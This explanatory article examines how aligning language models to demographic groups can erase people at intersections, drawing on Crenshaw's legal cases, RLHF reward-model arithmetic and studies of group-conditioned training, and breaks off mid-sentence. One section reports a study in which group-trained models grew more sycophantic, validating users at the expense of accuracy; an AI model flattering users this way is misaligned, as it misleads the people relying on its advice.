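# How aligning AI to demographic groups hides people who belong to several of them

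## What is intersectional erasure, and how does it arise in AI alignment?

Intersectional erasure is the loss of some people's views or needs when they are counted only as members of the larger groups they belong to. If a pollster publishes what women think and what Catholics think, but not what Catholic women think, a view common among Catholic women and rare elsewhere can disappear from the published results. The idea comes from American legal scholarship of the late 1980s. It is relevant to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, because some researchers now try to make language models reflect the values of particular groups, such as a country, a religion or a gender.

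A single-axis group is everyone who shares one attribute, such as all women or all Muslims. An intersection is everyone who shares a specific combination of two or more attributes. Researchers call an intersection a cell when they count it in a dataset.

### The General Motors case

Intersectionality is the theory that overlapping social positions, such as race and gender, can produce experiences and disadvantages that no single category captures. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named the theory in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that American courts, and much of the feminist and civil-rights movements, used a "single-axis framework" that overlooked Black women because it treated sex discrimination as something that happens to white women and race discrimination as something that happens to Black men or better-off Black people.

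The best known of her examples is a lawsuit that five Black women brought over layoffs at a General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis. GM laid people off by seniority, starting with the most recent hires, so its past hiring largely determined who lost their jobs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described that hiring in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. Some women worked in the cushion room, where the plant made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it employed 155 Black women, out of about 8,500 workers. In January 1974,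 after a recession began, GM cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off every Black woman in production but keeping the janitor.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), the plaintiffs wanted to sue as Black women. On 4 May 1976, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them, saying they could allege, in the words that Crenshaw quotes, "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". Among other grounds for rejecting the sex claim, the judge pointed out that GM had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Those women were white. The judge accepted that the race claim was viable but thought it belonged with another suit already pending against GM. The plaintiffs replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court rejected the combined claim without finding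 that GM had treated Black workers well.

One reason the judge gave for declining was that new protected classes might multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The worry has some basis, because each attribute added to a list multiplies the number of intersections. Anyone who collects data about people has the same problem.

Crenshaw argued that such a court protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of white women or of Black men. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning, upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed part. Crenshaw adds in a footnote that other courts, as in *Jefferies* (1980), held that the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act protect Black women. *DeGraffenreid* is therefore better evidence of how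 the lower court's kind of reasoning works than of what American law was.

In *DeGraffenreid* a broad category hid Black women, but in another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a narrow one left too few of them to prove discrimination. The plaintiff, a Black woman, had statistics showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs and a smaller one between Black and white men. The courts held that because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, she could not represent white women, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting just two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from such small numbers. Researchers who split survey data or AI training data into intersections can run into either problem.

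Crenshaw recognized that she might seem inconsistent for treating Black women as the same as other women in one case and different in the next. She answered with an analogy to a crash at an intersection, which may be caused by traffic from one direction or from several at once. Black women, she wrote, sometimes suffer the discrimination that white women suffer, sometimes what Black men suffer, often the two combined, and sometimes something that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". If this last kind is common, accurate statistics about women and about Black people, collected separately, will not be enough to work out the situation of Black women.

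### What the 1991 article added

Two years later, in *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) extended the argument from employment to violence against women of colour and sorted it under three headings.

Structural intersectionality concerns people's actual circumstances. Crenshaw's example is American immigration law, under which a foreigner who came to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent status. Many battered wives stayed with their husbands for fear of deportation. In 1990 Congress created a waiver for them, which required evidence from sources such as police, doctors, psychologists and social service agencies. In principle any battered wife could apply, but a woman with little English, no money and no private use of a telephone was the least likely to have such evidence. Crenshaw argued that she was also the most likely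 to be a woman of colour.

Crenshaw used "political intersectionality" to mean that women of colour belong to two groups whose campaigns often conflict. When she asked the Los Angeles police for domestic-violence figures by precinct, they refused. A police representative told her that campaigners against domestic violence feared opponents would use the figures to dismiss it as a minority problem, while people from minority communities feared the figures would make those communities look unusually violent. Neither fear was foolish, but together they kept back information that might have helped women of colour. A footnote adds that most crime statistics of the time were sorted by sex or by race, and none by both.

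The last heading, representational intersectionality, covers how a culture depicts women of colour and how arguments over those depictions can overlook the women's own situation. It is the heading closest to what a language model does, since a model's output is a kind of depiction.

Crenshaw called intersectionality a "provisional concept" and said she was not offering a total theory of identity. She focused on race and gender, but thought others could and should extend the concept to class, sexual orientation and age. She did not list religion, though nothing in her reasoning excludes it.

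### How a language model learns from preferences

A language model starts by learning to predict text, a great deal of it from the internet. The result can continue a passage in almost any voice but is not yet much use as an assistant. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in outline goes like this:

1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
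2. Raters, the people who judge model outputs, mark which answer they prefer. The collected judgments form a preference dataset.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be high where raters would probably have liked the answer.
4. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read enough answers themselves.

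The reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a joke about religion is acceptable. The reward model usually receives both judgments without information about who made which, and its score falls somewhere between them or nearer to the side with more raters. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes this as fitting a model to the "average" human preference, which treats differences between people as noise.

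Some of the disagreement can be lost even earlier, when a dataset is published with only the majority vote on each item, as Google's Davani and Prabhakaran (2025) describe in *Building AI for the pluralistic society*. In one set of sentiment judgments they discuss, Black raters agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did, so the majority labels left out more of their opinions than of other people's. Developers have been fairly open about the limits. The OpenAI researchers who introduced the method for language models wrote that they had aligned theirs to "a specific human reference group for a specific application" (quoted in Peter and Devlin, 2025, *Decentralising LLM Alignment*).

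Some evidence suggests that this stage narrows what a model will say. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers, before and after alignment training, with the spread of answers people gave in international opinion surveys. On their distance measure, where zero is a perfect match, Google's Gemma model went from 0.36 to 0.52 for American respondents and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents. All the models tested moved further from the survey answers on the opinion questions, some only slightly. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Because each comparison used a whole country, the results don't show whose views within the United States or Japan lost the most representation.

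### Three kinds of pluralism, and which of them need a group

Pluralistic alignment is work on making AI models reflect differing human values instead of one averaged set. The *Roadmap* split this work into three aims that the field still uses. A made-up question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), whether a city should expand its car-free streets, helps distinguish these aims. The residents might be divided, with half wanting a broad expansion, 30% wanting expansion with exemptions and 20% wanting no change.

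**Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", the span of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic answer about car-free streets would set out all the residents' positions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

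This definition does not require anyone to divide people into groups, but a method for meeting it can. Modular Pluralism, for example, consults a set of models that each represent a community and then merges their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach and offers an alternative in which one small model learns to give the whole range of views by itself. A group's size also matters, because the *Roadmap* suggests finding the window by surveying a population and keeping the answers that pass some minimum level of support. A view held by most members of a small intersection but hardly anyone else could easily fall below that minimum.

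**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. For example, a model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility should apply that priority when it discusses the streets. The perspective can be a value or a school of philosophy, but it is often a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists tailoring models to particular cultures as a popular use of steering, alongside personalisation for individual users. A group-conditioned model is one prompted or trained to answer as a named demographic group would.

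The definition allows steering to several attributes at once, since Sorensen and colleagues state that a steering attribute may be a set of attributes. They also warn that overly broad attributes risk "flattening" the people they represent, and that some cases may need an intersectional evaluation, citing Crenshaw's 1989 article. They don't explain how to conduct one.

**Distributional pluralism** means matching a population's spread of answers. If the model is asked about the streets many times, it should favour broad expansion about half the time. This definition requires choosing a group, because the model can't match a spread of answers until someone specifies whose answers to use. The *Roadmap* counts this as one of the idea's weaknesses, since it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

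Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone claiming pluralism must specify whose preferences define success and which of these aims they serve. Of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, they found 29 that made both clear enough to classify. Some pursued several combinations of the two, giving 38 entries. Success was measured against countries or regions in 17 entries, demographic subgroups in 14 and undivided populations in 7. All four Overton entries used an undivided population. The subgroup category includes groups defined by one attribute as well as by several, so the 14 entries don't show how often the works considered people at intersections. Wu and Bodhwani caution that an estimate by age and gender together differs from an estimate by gender alone.

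### Someone whom three accurate models can miss

Suppose a queer woman who attends religious services every week is about to marry another woman, and she asks a chatbot how to tell her congregation. The chatbot's developer has group-conditioned models for her nationality, her religion and her gender, and survey data support each model.

The answer from the model for her nationality might be that her private life is none of the congregation's business, because most of her compatriots see religion that way. The model for her religion might give her most of her fellow believers' view of marriage, and advice to talk to a member of the clergy before going further. The model for her gender would reflect women in general, few of whom are both queer and devout. Each answer is accurate for its group, but she could read all of them without finding anything from a person who takes both the faith and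 the marriage as given and wants to know how to keep the two. A fourth model, for queer people, might not help much either, if most of the queer people in its data have no religion and would advise her to leave.

Matching a group's whole distribution of views would be fairer to her than giving only the group's most common answer. But even a model that matched her religion's distribution perfectly would produce a view like hers only as often as it occurs among all believers, which may be hardly ever.

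The example is invented, and it would be a mistake to assume we know the woman's opinions. Many religious people disagree with their clergy, and some queer believers accept their congregation's teaching on marriage. We can't infer what she thinks or needs from the models' accuracy about groups.

### Three places where people go missing

Peter and Devlin already use "erasure" for a representational harm of AI, in which a model's outputs consistently leave out certain perspectives. They distinguish it from reification, in which a model reduces a complex identity to a rigid, one-dimensional stereotype. Their definition of erasure concerns a model's outputs, but people can also be left out at earlier stages.

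Intersectional erasure can arise because a group is absent from the data. Researchers may have recruited no queer religious women as raters, or only two. Or the survey may not have asked about sexuality, so analysts can't identify these women even if they took part. The crime statistics sorted by sex or by race, but never by both, had this last problem.

People can be absent from the training target, which is whatever the developer trains the model to match, such as a majority label, a reward score, or a country's distribution of answers. A woman may be in the data, with her attributes recorded, and still have almost no effect on a target built from larger groups. This form of erasure most closely parallels *DeGraffenreid*, where figures on Black women were available but the court's categories did not include them.

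*Absence from the answers* is what a user sees. Either of the other absences may cause it, but it can also arise without them, for instance when a model that could represent a minority view gives the most common answer every time.

One of the three absences can also occur without the others. A woman whom no preference dataset includes may still get a good answer, because the model learned from text that people like her wrote online, or because she explained her situation in the conversation. Fixing one absence may also do nothing for another. If a developer recruits a hundred more queer religious women as raters and then takes a majority vote across all raters, the data have improved but the target may hardly change.

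How often any of this happens is an empirical question that definitions cannot settle. How can an average be right about a group but wrong about people inside it, and at what point in training do such averages enter? How many people do existing datasets include at each intersection? Their views may mostly be what one would guess from their separate groups, in which case much of the worry would shrink. What does a model do when a user tells it several of her identities at once? Proposed remedies include better sampling, statistical methods that use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small subgroups, models of individuals or shared values instead of demographic groups, and a direct say for the people concerned. Which of these work, and for whom? Scholars dispute whether statistical subgroups capture Crenshaw's theory at all, so would even a complete set of finer groups deliver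 what she was asking for?

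## How can an accurate group average be wrong for people inside the group?

An exactly correct group average can be badly wrong about some of the group's members, even when no one has made a mistake. This can happen arithmetically in several ways, which are easier to understand using one set of numbers.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, including its percentages. A woman asks an assistant how to reconcile her faith with her sexuality. The assistant can restate the faith's orthodox teaching (A), advise her to leave the faith (B), or offer affirming sources from within it (C). Suppose a perfect survey asks women which answer they would want, and everyone replies honestly.

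| | Women | A: restate teaching | B: advise leaving | C: affirming sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight believers | 960 | 768 (80%) | 96 (10%) | 96 (10%) |
| Queer believers | 40 | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 32 (80%) |
| Queer women outside the faith | 360 | 18 (5%) | 270 (75%) | 72 (20%) |
| **All women of the faith** | 1,000 | 772 (77.2%) | 100 (10%) | 128 (12.8%) |
| **All queer women** | 400 | 22 (5.5%) | 274 (68.5%) | 104 (26%) |

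The 40 queer believers count towards both totals, and 80% of them want C. But a model that matches women of the faith will mostly give A, and a model that matches queer women will mostly give B. A developer might try to serve a woman who belongs to both groups by mixing the two averages equally. That gives 41.35% for A, 39.25% for B and 19.4% for C, so C comes last. Whatever the weights, C stays between 12.8% and 26%, while the leading answer never drops below about 40%.

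### Small weight in an average

Split any group into an intersection and everyone else. If the intersection makes up a share *w* of the group, a share *x* of the intersection wants some answer, and a share *y* of the others wants it, then the group's average *m* is

*m* = *w*·*x* + (1 − *w*)·*y*

For C among women of the faith, that is 0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 10 = 12.8. The same calculation works for any number of parts, and it is exact whatever the people are like. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call this general version the accounting identity in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*.

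Rearranging it gives the error from using the group's average as an estimate for the intersection:

*x* − *m* = (1 − *w*)·(*x* − *y*)

Here the error is 0.96 × 70, or 67.2 percentage points. Nobody looking at the average would notice it. If queer believers came to want C no more often than straight believers do, their support for C would fall by 70 points, but the faith's average would fall by only 2.8 points, which is less than the margin of error in many opinion polls. If each group's opinions stayed the same, queer women would have to make up more than half of the faith's women for C to become its most popular answer. Among queer women, believers would have to make up more than 44%.

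Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, carried this over to reward models. They showed that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns the weighted sum of the subgroups' preferences. They also derived a minimum distance between the parameters of that pooled reward model and the ones that would suit a particular subgroup:

distance ≥ *ε*(1 − *η*) / 4*D*

Here *η* is the subgroup's share of the population, *ε* is how much more distinctive its preferences are than any other subgroup's, and *D* is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent a text inside the model. If a subgroup is already small, its exact size hardly matters, since shrinking it from 4% to 1% raises (1 − *η*) only from 0.96 to 0.99. How badly a pooled model fits a small subgroup therefore depends mostly on how distinctive its preferences are, and the fit is worst for subgroups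 that are both small and distinctive.

An experiment with film reviews shows that a minority's preference can go unmet even when it doesn't conflict with the majority's. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't mind the sentiment. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, but the model trained on a single reward for both wrote very positive reviews without keeping them short.

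### Keeping only the most common answer

A developer can also summarise a group by its modal answer, the one that more members choose than any other. If *p*(*a*) is the share of the group that wants answer *a*, the share of people whose choice this leaves out is 1 − max *p*(*a*).

The most common answer among women of the faith is A, which leaves out the 228 women in 1,000 who chose something else. Among queer women it is B, which leaves out 126 in 400. In each case, 36 of the 40 queer believers are among those left out.

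This problem is different from small weight, and more severe. A model that reproduces the faith's whole distribution would still offer C about one time in eight, but a model that gives only the most common answer would never offer it. Even if support for C in the faith tripled, with all the gain coming from A, the second model would still never offer C, because A would lead by 51.6% to 38.4%.

Some training recipes go further. For example, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds its training data by pairing a reply that expresses the group's most common option, marked as preferred, with a reply that expresses any other option, marked as rejected. For women of the faith, this would train the model against answering C.

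### Different people behind the same averages

Suppose 28 of the queer believers switch from C to B, while 28 straight believers and 28 queer women outside the faith switch from B to C. Every average in the bottom two rows of the table stays the same. But now 80% of queer believers want advice to leave the faith, and only 10% want affirming sources.

Someone who has only the two averages cannot tell which of these populations is the real one. The averages are marginal distributions, which show how answers are spread over one attribute at a time. Telling the populations apart requires the joint distribution, which covers combinations of attributes, and more precise averages would not provide it.

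The averages do set some limits. The intersection's share *x* is highest if nobody else in the group wants the answer, and lowest if everybody else does. So

max(0, (*m* − (1 − *w*)) / *w*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(1, *m* / *w*)

These limits are useless for C, since both averages are consistent with anything from 0% to 100%. They support a firm conclusion only for A. Only 22 queer women want A, so at most 22 of the 40 queer believers (55%) can want it. In general, the limits rule something out only if the group's average is below *w* or above 1 − *w*. If an intersection makes up 4% of a group, the group's average has to be below 4% or above 96%.

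Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, trace this "method of bounds" to Duncan and Davis in 1953. They show that the limits are sharp, meaning that every value inside them fits the averages, so only more information can narrow them. When they applied the method to Covid-19 vaccination in American counties, the limits were too wide to rule out equal vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans. They then assumed that local conditions reinforce any difference between the parties, which cut the range for the difference by about 67% and ruled out equal rates. They supported this assumption with roughly a million individual health records. Even a modest assumption about what happens inside a group may need individual data to support it.

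All of this assumes that the developer knows how many people are in the intersection. If a share *a* of a population belongs to one group and a share *b* to another, the share in both can be anything from max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to min(*a*, *b*). In a country where 30% of women belong to the faith and 6% are queer, queer believers could be anywhere from none to 6% of women.

People often guess how individuals behave from aggregate figures, an error known as the ecological fallacy. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate it with George Wallace, the segregationist candidate in the 1968 American presidential election. In North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace more votes, which might suggest that Black voters supported him. But in a survey at the time, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The extra votes came from white people, whose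 support for Wallace was higher in areas where more Black people lived. In neighbouring South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave him fewer votes.

Approval rates can be equal across races and across genders even when some subgroups are always approved and others never are. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly and independently into Black and white people and into men and women. A program approves all Black men and all white women, and rejects all Black women and all white men. Because it approves half of each race and half of each gender, an auditor who checks race and gender separately will find nothing wrong. The researchers report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets.

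### Adding up the differences

Since averages alone can't settle what an intersection wants, an analyst has to assume something. A natural assumption is that each attribute shifts opinion by its own amount and the shifts add up. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, write this additive rule as

*p*(both) = *p*(first group) + *p*(second group) − *p*(population)

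The rule subtracts the population's baseline because each group's figure already includes it, so it would otherwise count twice. This sometimes produces a negative share, which is set to zero before the rest are rescaled.

In the faith example, suppose also that 30% of all women in the population favor A, 45% favor B and 25% favor C.

| Percentage points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women of the faith | 77.2 | 10 | 12.8 |
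| Plus queer women | 5.5 | 68.5 | 26 |
| Minus all women | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| **Additive forecast** | 52.7 | 33.5 | 13.8 |
| What queer believers want | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| **Interaction** | −42.7 | −23.5 | +66.2 |

The forecast ranks C last, though four in five of these women want it. The assumed population doesn't explain this error, because the forecast for C would reach only 38.8% even if no one in that population chose C.

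The sum misses the interaction between the two group memberships. The interaction is large in this example because the question matters differently to women who belong to both groups. A queer woman who wants to keep her faith has a conflict to resolve that straight believers and queer women outside the faith do not. But the example is invented, and the interaction could have been set to any size, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Rennard and Xypolopoulos find that real answers in American surveys come close to the additive forecast.

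Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, found different conditions under which separate groups are enough. For automated decisions, the attributes have to be statistically independent both in the whole population and among people who get the same outcome. Shares then multiply instead of adding. For C, this gives 12.8% × 26% ÷ 25%, or 13.3%, which is no better than the additive forecast. The same calculation gives 14.2% for A and 15.2% for B. The three shares should add up to 100% but come to about 43%, so the conditions can't hold here. Kearns and colleagues' imaginary program meets only the first condition, because race and gender are unrelated in the whole population but every Black person it approves is a man. Molina and Loiseau write that real data almost never satisfy both conditions.

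### What a reward model learns when it cannot see who is rating

So far every woman has named her favourite answer, but a reward model usually learns from anonymous comparisons between two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a standard reward model learns when there is "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input.

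Such a model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*):

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Training looks for the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative:

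*BC*(*a*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *P*(*a* over *b*), summed over all *n* answers *b*

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, at the best fit, the model gives a higher score to the answer with the higher Borda count. This is because each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score, and real training has neither.

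A Borda count scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins, so the winner can differ from the majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best.

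The outcome in the faith example now depends on second choices. Suppose again that the two groups are mixed equally, and that the women who want C split evenly between A and B as their second choice. If everyone who wants A or B puts C second, 58.65% of raters prefer C to A and 60.75% prefer it to B. C's average win rate is then 59.7%, against 46.2% for A and 44.1% for B, so the reward model scores C highest. If they put C last instead, with everyone's first choice unchanged, C's average falls to 19.4% and it scores lowest.

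A pooled reward model could therefore serve queer believers rather well if the other women can accept C as a compromise, but separate models for each group could not. In a reward model trained only on women of the faith, A wins whatever the second choices are, and in one trained only on queer women, B does. Dividing the data by group removes C's only way to win. This is a real argument against single-axis group-conditioned models, though it depends on other people's tolerance. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics have long complained that it rewards bland ones. If C wins this way, it may be a milder answer than the women who need it would have chosen.

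Common ways of preparing data change the rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers replace each set of judgments with a majority vote before training, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, blue beats red in the colour example. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that in practice each comparison usually gets only one label. They show that if one answer beats every other in those labels, the reward model will give it the top score, which they see as one reason RLHF works as well as it does. But they also show that RLHF fails a condition they call group preference matching, which requires the spread of a model's answers to be fair across subgroups.

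Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by twenty units each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the model learns to do that.

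Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from raters' comparisons of answers, however many comparisons there are. Halpern and colleagues give the simplest reason, which is that when raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases under fairly mild conditions. Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

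Researchers disagree about how large the loss is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures it as the ratio between the best achievable average benefit and what the trained model delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reports that the earlier paper showed this ratio can grow exponentially as raters' choices follow their preferences more strictly. It analyzes RLHF with limits on how extreme the rewards can get, and concludes that this is a decent method for raising average benefit. Even if that is right, we could conclude little from it about how well the model serves the 40 queer believers, who count for 4% of the average benefit among women of the faith, just as they count for 4% of the average opinion.

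### When averaging does no harm

The error (1 − *w*)(*x* − *y*) is zero when people in the intersection want the same thing as everyone else in the group. This is probably close to true for many requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or explaining photosynthesis.

Averages also do little harm if opinions are additive, but only if the developer adds together each group's difference from the population average. Suppose 20% of a population wants some answer, along with 30% of each of two groups. Each group is 10 points above the population, so the additive forecast for people in both groups is 40%. Mixing the two groups' averages gives 30%, which is too low, even though the developer could have calculated 40% from the same averages.

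Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model's learned ranking matches average benefit if raters' differences behave like random noise, where the noise for each answer is independent of the noise for the others and follows the same distribution. Careless raters might meet this condition, but the faith example doesn't, because a woman's dislike of A is a good clue that she wants B or C.

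Whether a group average is appropriate also depends on what it is used for. A congregation that can print only one leaflet has to choose one text for everybody, and the average of its members' views is a reasonable place to start. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

Splitting people into finer groups reduces the error but does not remove it. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that even if white raters are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, this need not be true of every white rater. They suggest that groups based on one attribute may be too coarse. But even in the finer group of 40 queer believers in the example, eight do not want C, so a model that gave C to everyone in that group would be wrong about one in five of them.

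## Where do group averages enter when models are trained to reflect groups?

Developers who want a model to reflect a group have to turn many people's answers into training examples and then score the result. Either stage can hide people who belong to several groups, usually because of a step the developers had a sensible reason to take.

### Training on a group's most common answer

The method in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* starts with 1,506 questions that the Pew Research Center asked its American survey panel.

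1. The researchers sorted respondents into 13 groups on five separate axes. Political leaning and gender had two groups each, while education, income and marital status had three each.
2. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message that someone might send to a chatbot, and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer.
3. For each group, they paired replies as described in the previous section, with the modal answer "chosen" and any other answer "rejected". They used a question only if more than 30 of the group's members had answered it.
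4. They dropped a question from an axis if all the groups on that axis had the same modal answer.
5. They trained a separate version of the model for each group. The most successful method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and directly makes chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

A divorced Republican woman's answers count separately towards Republicans, women and previously married people, but no version of the model represents people who belong to all three groups. The groups are not defined by race, religion or sexuality, so a queer religious woman is represented only through her other attributes, such as her gender.

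Step 3 removes most of the disagreement within a group. Step 4, which is easier to overlook, drops a question from the gender data if men and women had the same modal answer, even if religious women answered it quite differently from everyone else. Only 450 of the 1,065 training questions remained for gender. The researchers reasoned that the dropped questions contain nothing that distinguishes the groups. That is true of men and women as wholes, but dropping the questions also removes any evidence that a smaller group of women answered them differently.

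The floor of 30 respondents makes statistical sense, because the most common answer among a handful of people could easily change if a few more responded. But an intersection that makes up 1% of respondents would clear the floor only if more than 3,000 people answered the question. To keep their groups large, the researchers also combined divorced, separated and widowed people and left out people who leaned towards neither party. They acknowledge that a model trained this way to reflect a group "carries its plurality and not its range".

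They defend the choice by saying that a chatbot usually takes one stance in a conversation, and they "claim nothing about reproducing within-group spread". This is fair as a description of an experiment, but it would be less reassuring if a company offered women the version trained on women's modal answers as one that represents them.

By its own standard, the training worked. Averaged over four small open models, the share of test questions on which the model favoured the group's modal answer rose from about 40% to 47%. A one-line persona prompt reached only 41%. Every group improved on average, but the gaps between groups grew:

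| Match with the group's modal answer | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

The gap also widened between people who had never married and those who were married or living with a partner. The differences for education and income were too uncertain to count as findings. All groups on an axis had the same number of training examples, so unequal amounts of data don't explain the gaps. The researchers warn against treating the gaps as proof of unfairness, since some groups' views may have been further from the model's answers before training, or some groups may disagree more among themselves.

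The study's main subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers tested the trained models on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, using posts where the community had decided they had. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating towards the poster, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less so. In one post, a man had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-trained model's reply supported him, while its Republican-trained counterpart's reply defended workplace policies.

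The most similar item in the training data was a survey question about cutting working hours for family reasons, and the most common answer differed between the two parties. This similarity doesn't prove that the question caused the replies. But if a group's most common answers carry over in this way, people who disagree with their group's usual view will see it in personal advice as well as in answers to survey questions.

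### Combining raters who disagree

Majority voting keeps only the most common label from a handful of raters, just as the modal answer keeps only the most common response from a whole group. Voting gives developers one clean label for each item and removes some careless mistakes, but it also removes any sincere dissent.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured what this costs. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, scoring toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Each reply had about three raters, who disagreed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers then trained models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

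| Ratings used in training | Change in the model's toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences between methods may be due to the amount of data, since requiring full agreement leaves few items to train on. But the amount of data explains less well why averaging reduced toxicity much more than using a single rater, when both leave one rating per item. Majority voting seems to discard useful information.

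But this is weak evidence that keeping every rating helps the dissenters. Averaging did almost as well, and an average doesn't preserve individual views. In addition, the outcome was toxicity as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and nobody asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the new model.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings of particular groups, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White raters scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black raters. But members of the same group disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the groups' toxicity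 ratings.

None of these comparisons involved an intersection. The study's statistical analysis of the ratings also estimated separate effects for gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, with no terms for combinations. It could estimate how women's ratings differ from men's and how Black participants' ratings differ from White participants', but not whether Black women's ratings differ from what adding those two effects would predict. Sample size was a constraint, as only 138 participants were Black, and the researchers merged "conservative" with "rather conservative" to have enough conservative participants.

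### Building intersections from national statistics

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups defined by several traits at once. Its method estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question without using anyone's survey answers. It always divides people by age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is also relevant to the question, but the model cannot choose sexual orientation.

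The method then needs to know how many people are in each combination. Public statistics usually give only marginal distributions, such as the share of a country that is Muslim or has a degree, so the researchers multiply them:

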